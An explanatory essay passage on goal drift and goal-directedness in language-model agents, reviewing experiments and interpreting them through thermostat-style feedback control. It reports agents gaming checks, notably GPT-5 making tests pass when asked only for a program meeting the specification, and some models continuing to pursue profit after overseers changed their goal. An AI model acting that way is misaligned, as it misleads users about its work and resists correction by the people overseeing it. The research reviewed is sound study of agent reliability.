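In a harder version, agents were instructed to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to reducing emissions, and then return to the original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters of pursuing profit, or more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The agents were generally worse at selling their old shares than at buying suitable new ones.

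Arike and colleagues then tried to find out why. When they replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length, drift was much lower in nearly every case, so length alone explained little. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own messages with random strings, drift rose with the number of such examples. They concluded that agents tend to copy patterns in their earlier behaviour, but called this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

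In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model showed essentially no drift over 30 quarters except GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison. They then had the newer models take over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the stated goal, but in a longer test that also involved a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered completely every time.

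In that longer test, most of the other models identified the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable shares they had inherited. This looks more like a failure to correct part of the error than a lost setpoint. The setting also matters, since nearly all the models recovered from inherited drift in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put patients in order.

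A room heated under thermostat control has no equivalent of inherited drift. The heater's earlier output affects the thermostat only through the temperature, but a language model's input also includes a record of the agent's earlier actions. If one unsuitable purchase makes another more likely, that record adds positive feedback to a loop meant to correct deviations.

### Drift that settles at a level

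In conversations, drift may level off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next tokens at each turn with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which received the original goal. Their measure of divergence, *D*, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. They propose that

next *D* = *D* + *g*(*D*) + *η* − *δ*

where *g* is a systematic tendency to rise or fall, *η* is random variation and *δ* is the effect of a reminder of the goal. If *g* becomes negative when *D* is large, divergence settles around a fixed level, which they call a contextual equilibrium.

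One of their tasks asked models to rewrite a passage over eight turns as three formal bullet points, while further instructions asked for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. Divergence went up and down without growing steadily. To estimate where it settled, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes between turns:

change in *D* = *a* + *bD*

A negative *b* means that high values of *D* tend to fall, and the expected change is zero when *D* is −*a*/*b*. For Llama-3.1-8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so the expected change is zero when *D* is about 20.4.

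They interpret a negative *b* as a restoring force, but random scatter also produces a negative *b*. Suppose that each turn's divergence is an independent draw from a distribution with mean *m*. The next value is expected to be *m* whatever the current value *D* is, so the expected change is *m* − *D*. The fitted line then has a slope of −1 and an apparent equilibrium at *m*, and it accounts for half the variation in the changes, although nothing pulls the divergence back. Without reminders, the results for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1-70B were almost exactly what scatter alone would give, with slopes of −0.96 and −1.05 and each line accounting for 49 per cent of the variation.

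The slope for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders was −2.44, but this estimate is probably unreliable because eight turns provide too few changes to fit a line well. If it were accurate, each deviation from the equilibrium would become 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction at the next turn, and *D* would never settle.

The evidence that reminders help is stronger. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6 to 12 per cent. Average scores from another model, which rated how well the responses fitted the goal, rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. However, the estimated equilibrium for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders.

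Even if such an equilibrium exists, it is a resting point rather than a goal, since nobody set a divergence of 15 as the target. The reminders also came at fixed turns regardless of what the model was doing, like a heater on a timer. To close the loop, a scaffold would have to measure the drift and remind the model when it grew too large.

### Measuring how fully a model pursues a goal

An agent can miss its goal because it lacks the ability to reach it or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with a ratio:

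goal-directedness = (actual result − random result)/(best result for its abilities − random result)

A model would score 2/3 if it built a tower of 17 centimetres when random choices averaged 15 and full use of its abilities would give 18. A weak model can therefore score 1 by doing as well as it can.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks. Each measurement of a block's height had an error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of that height, but the model could measure each block any number of times. If two blocks were 10 and 9 centimetres tall, one measurement of each would put them in the wrong order about 23 per cent of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each would reduce that to about 1 per cent.

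Everitt and colleagues also asked each model just to estimate the height of a block, to find out what it could do. All eight models took significantly more measurements on this task than when measuring was part of a larger one. In a larger task, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor arrangement. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped a little.

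In feedback terms, these models had the right target but corrected their errors too weakly, much as a thermostat with low gain leaves a room too cold. The ratio depends on the researchers' estimate of what a model can do, which assumes that the model uses its full ability on the short tasks. If it doesn't, the ratio overstates its goal-directedness.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also looked inside a model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it navigated small text grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid did not significantly change its performance. But when a grid contained a key that had no use, the model still collected it in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The study suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the written goal didn't always override this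 association. The reinforcement-learning agents that hoarded keys behaved similarly, though they had learned to do so from reward.

The researchers trained a separate network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe's estimate of the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would, on average, have been right on the reconstructed one, which suggests faulty sensing more than a weak goal.

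The researchers tested whether this internal information affected behaviour by copying in activity from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Copying any one of three selected layers of the network never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer changed it only at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the answer. The first is close to giving the model a different grid, and the second is close to copying the answer. So although a probe could read the location, the experiment didn't find a part of the network that could be adjusted to control the move.

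### The proposal for an agent cybernetics

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose cybernetics as the missing theory of such agents. They turn six of its older ideas into design principles:

| Idea in cybernetics | Proposed principle for agents |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Make the agent use each result before it acts again |
| Requisite variety | Give it enough distinctions and responses for its surroundings |
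| Homeostasis | Keep the goal stable, and revise it only after persistent failure |
| The black box | Learn how an unfamiliar system works by trying things out |
| Second-order cybernetics | Have the agent monitor its own reasoning |
| Channel capacity | Remove text that doesn't help with the next decision |

The first principle applies literally to real agents. A test report enters the model's input and can change its next edit, so the loop is as physical as the one in a heated room. The principle also applies to a failure that Wang and colleagues call feedback blindness. An agent may receive a report of a failed test and then repeat its previous plan. The loop is then in effect open, because the report makes no difference to the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scaffold reject any edit after a failed test unless the agent first writes a diagnosis.

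Requisite variety is a theorem, but it applies only loosely to agents. Suppose a system can develop 12 different faults and its regulator has three responses. At least one response must then serve four or more faults, and if those faults lead to different results under that response, the regulator can't make every result the same. That condition doesn't always hold, since an agent that deletes a damaged program and installs a clean copy can deal with any number of faults using one response. There is also no standard way to count the distinguishable states of a language model or of the internet, so the inequality adds little to the sensible advice to give agents suitable tools.

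Homeostasis is only an analogy when applied to goals, because an agent that loses track of its goal does something else instead of dying. Wang and colleagues attribute drift to the goal becoming diluted as text accumulates, but Arike and colleagues found that length alone produced little drift. Wang and colleagues also recommend restating the goal every 20 to 50 steps. The results with reminders give this some support, but the interval is a design suggestion, not an experimental finding.

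### Applying the three checks

The first check is to change the target without changing how strongly the system resists disturbances. Menon and colleagues came close to this. They let agents pursue profit for 15 quarters, then edited the system prompt to name emissions instead and observed the next 10 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched.

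The check also requires resistance to stay the same when the target changes. The older models in Arike and colleagues' experiment drifted much more from the profit goal than from the emissions goal, so changing their target seems to have changed their resistance too. But the messages pushing towards each goal were different, and one set may have been more persuasive.

Language-model agents often pass the disturbance check. The newer models kept to their goal despite months of simulated complaints, and a coding agent can repair a test that someone else broke. Agents also performed worse when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, as we would expect if they had been using the tests to correct errors. They resisted inherited drift less well, even though they could still read the goal.

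The embodiment check tests whether the same goal in another form has the same effect, and the results are mixed. Rotating a grid made no difference to GPT-OSS-20B. Menon and colleagues found that several models drifted less when the prompt stated that the whole budget included shares the agent already held. A stricter prompt can change the goal, though. Telling an agent to stop when the tests are faulty adds an instruction that "follow the specification" leaves out, so the effect of wording in *ImpossibleBench* isn't purely a failure of this check. A cleaner experiment would give agents several paraphrases that people agree mean the same thing.

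### Setpoint, input or somebody else's purpose

The case for treating the goal text as a real setpoint is strongest when the scaffold and model are considered together. The text stays the same while the agent's actions vary, so it meets Montévil and Mossio's condition for a constraint. It affects both what the agent does and when the loop stops. In Claude Code, typing a new goal replaces the old one. Codex protects the goal further. The model can mark it as complete, but according to *Codex CLI /goal* (2026), only the user can pause, resume or clear it.

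On the deflationary view, the goal text is one more input to next-word prediction. A thermostat receives its setting and sensor reading through separate connections, but a language model receives its goal, test reports, emails and its own earlier actions as a single sequence of tokens. Training has to teach it which parts to treat as a goal. When Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. Models would not differ so much if the text's place in the input were enough to make it a setpoint.

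This explains why other text can interfere with a goal, but the goal could still be a setpoint. A voltage in a thermostat is also one input among others to a circuit, and it counts as a setpoint because of how the circuit responds to it. GPT-5.1 responds to its system prompt in much the same way across these tests, so "its goal is to maximise profit" predicts what it will do in this simulated firm. For the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, that description would have been misleading after the prompt changed. Whether a written goal acts as a setpoint therefore depends on the model and the situation, as well as on the scaffold.

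Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros raise a different objection in *Transforming Agency* (2024). They argue that language models are not autonomous agents, because the models don't produce and maintain themselves, set their own norms or goals, or act as the lasting source of their interactions with the world. They accept that the models can still carry out tasks whose purpose people supply. A scaffold lets an agent work for hours without a new prompt, but the user still starts the work.

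Their argument is compatible with the goal text being a setpoint, since a thermostat's setting also comes from somebody else. But an agent that lacks goals of its own, in their sense, may still have tendencies that nobody wrote into its instructions, and replacing the goal text leaves these in place. GPT-OSS-20B moved towards useless keys, and GPT-5 made tests pass when the prompt asked only for a program that met the specification.
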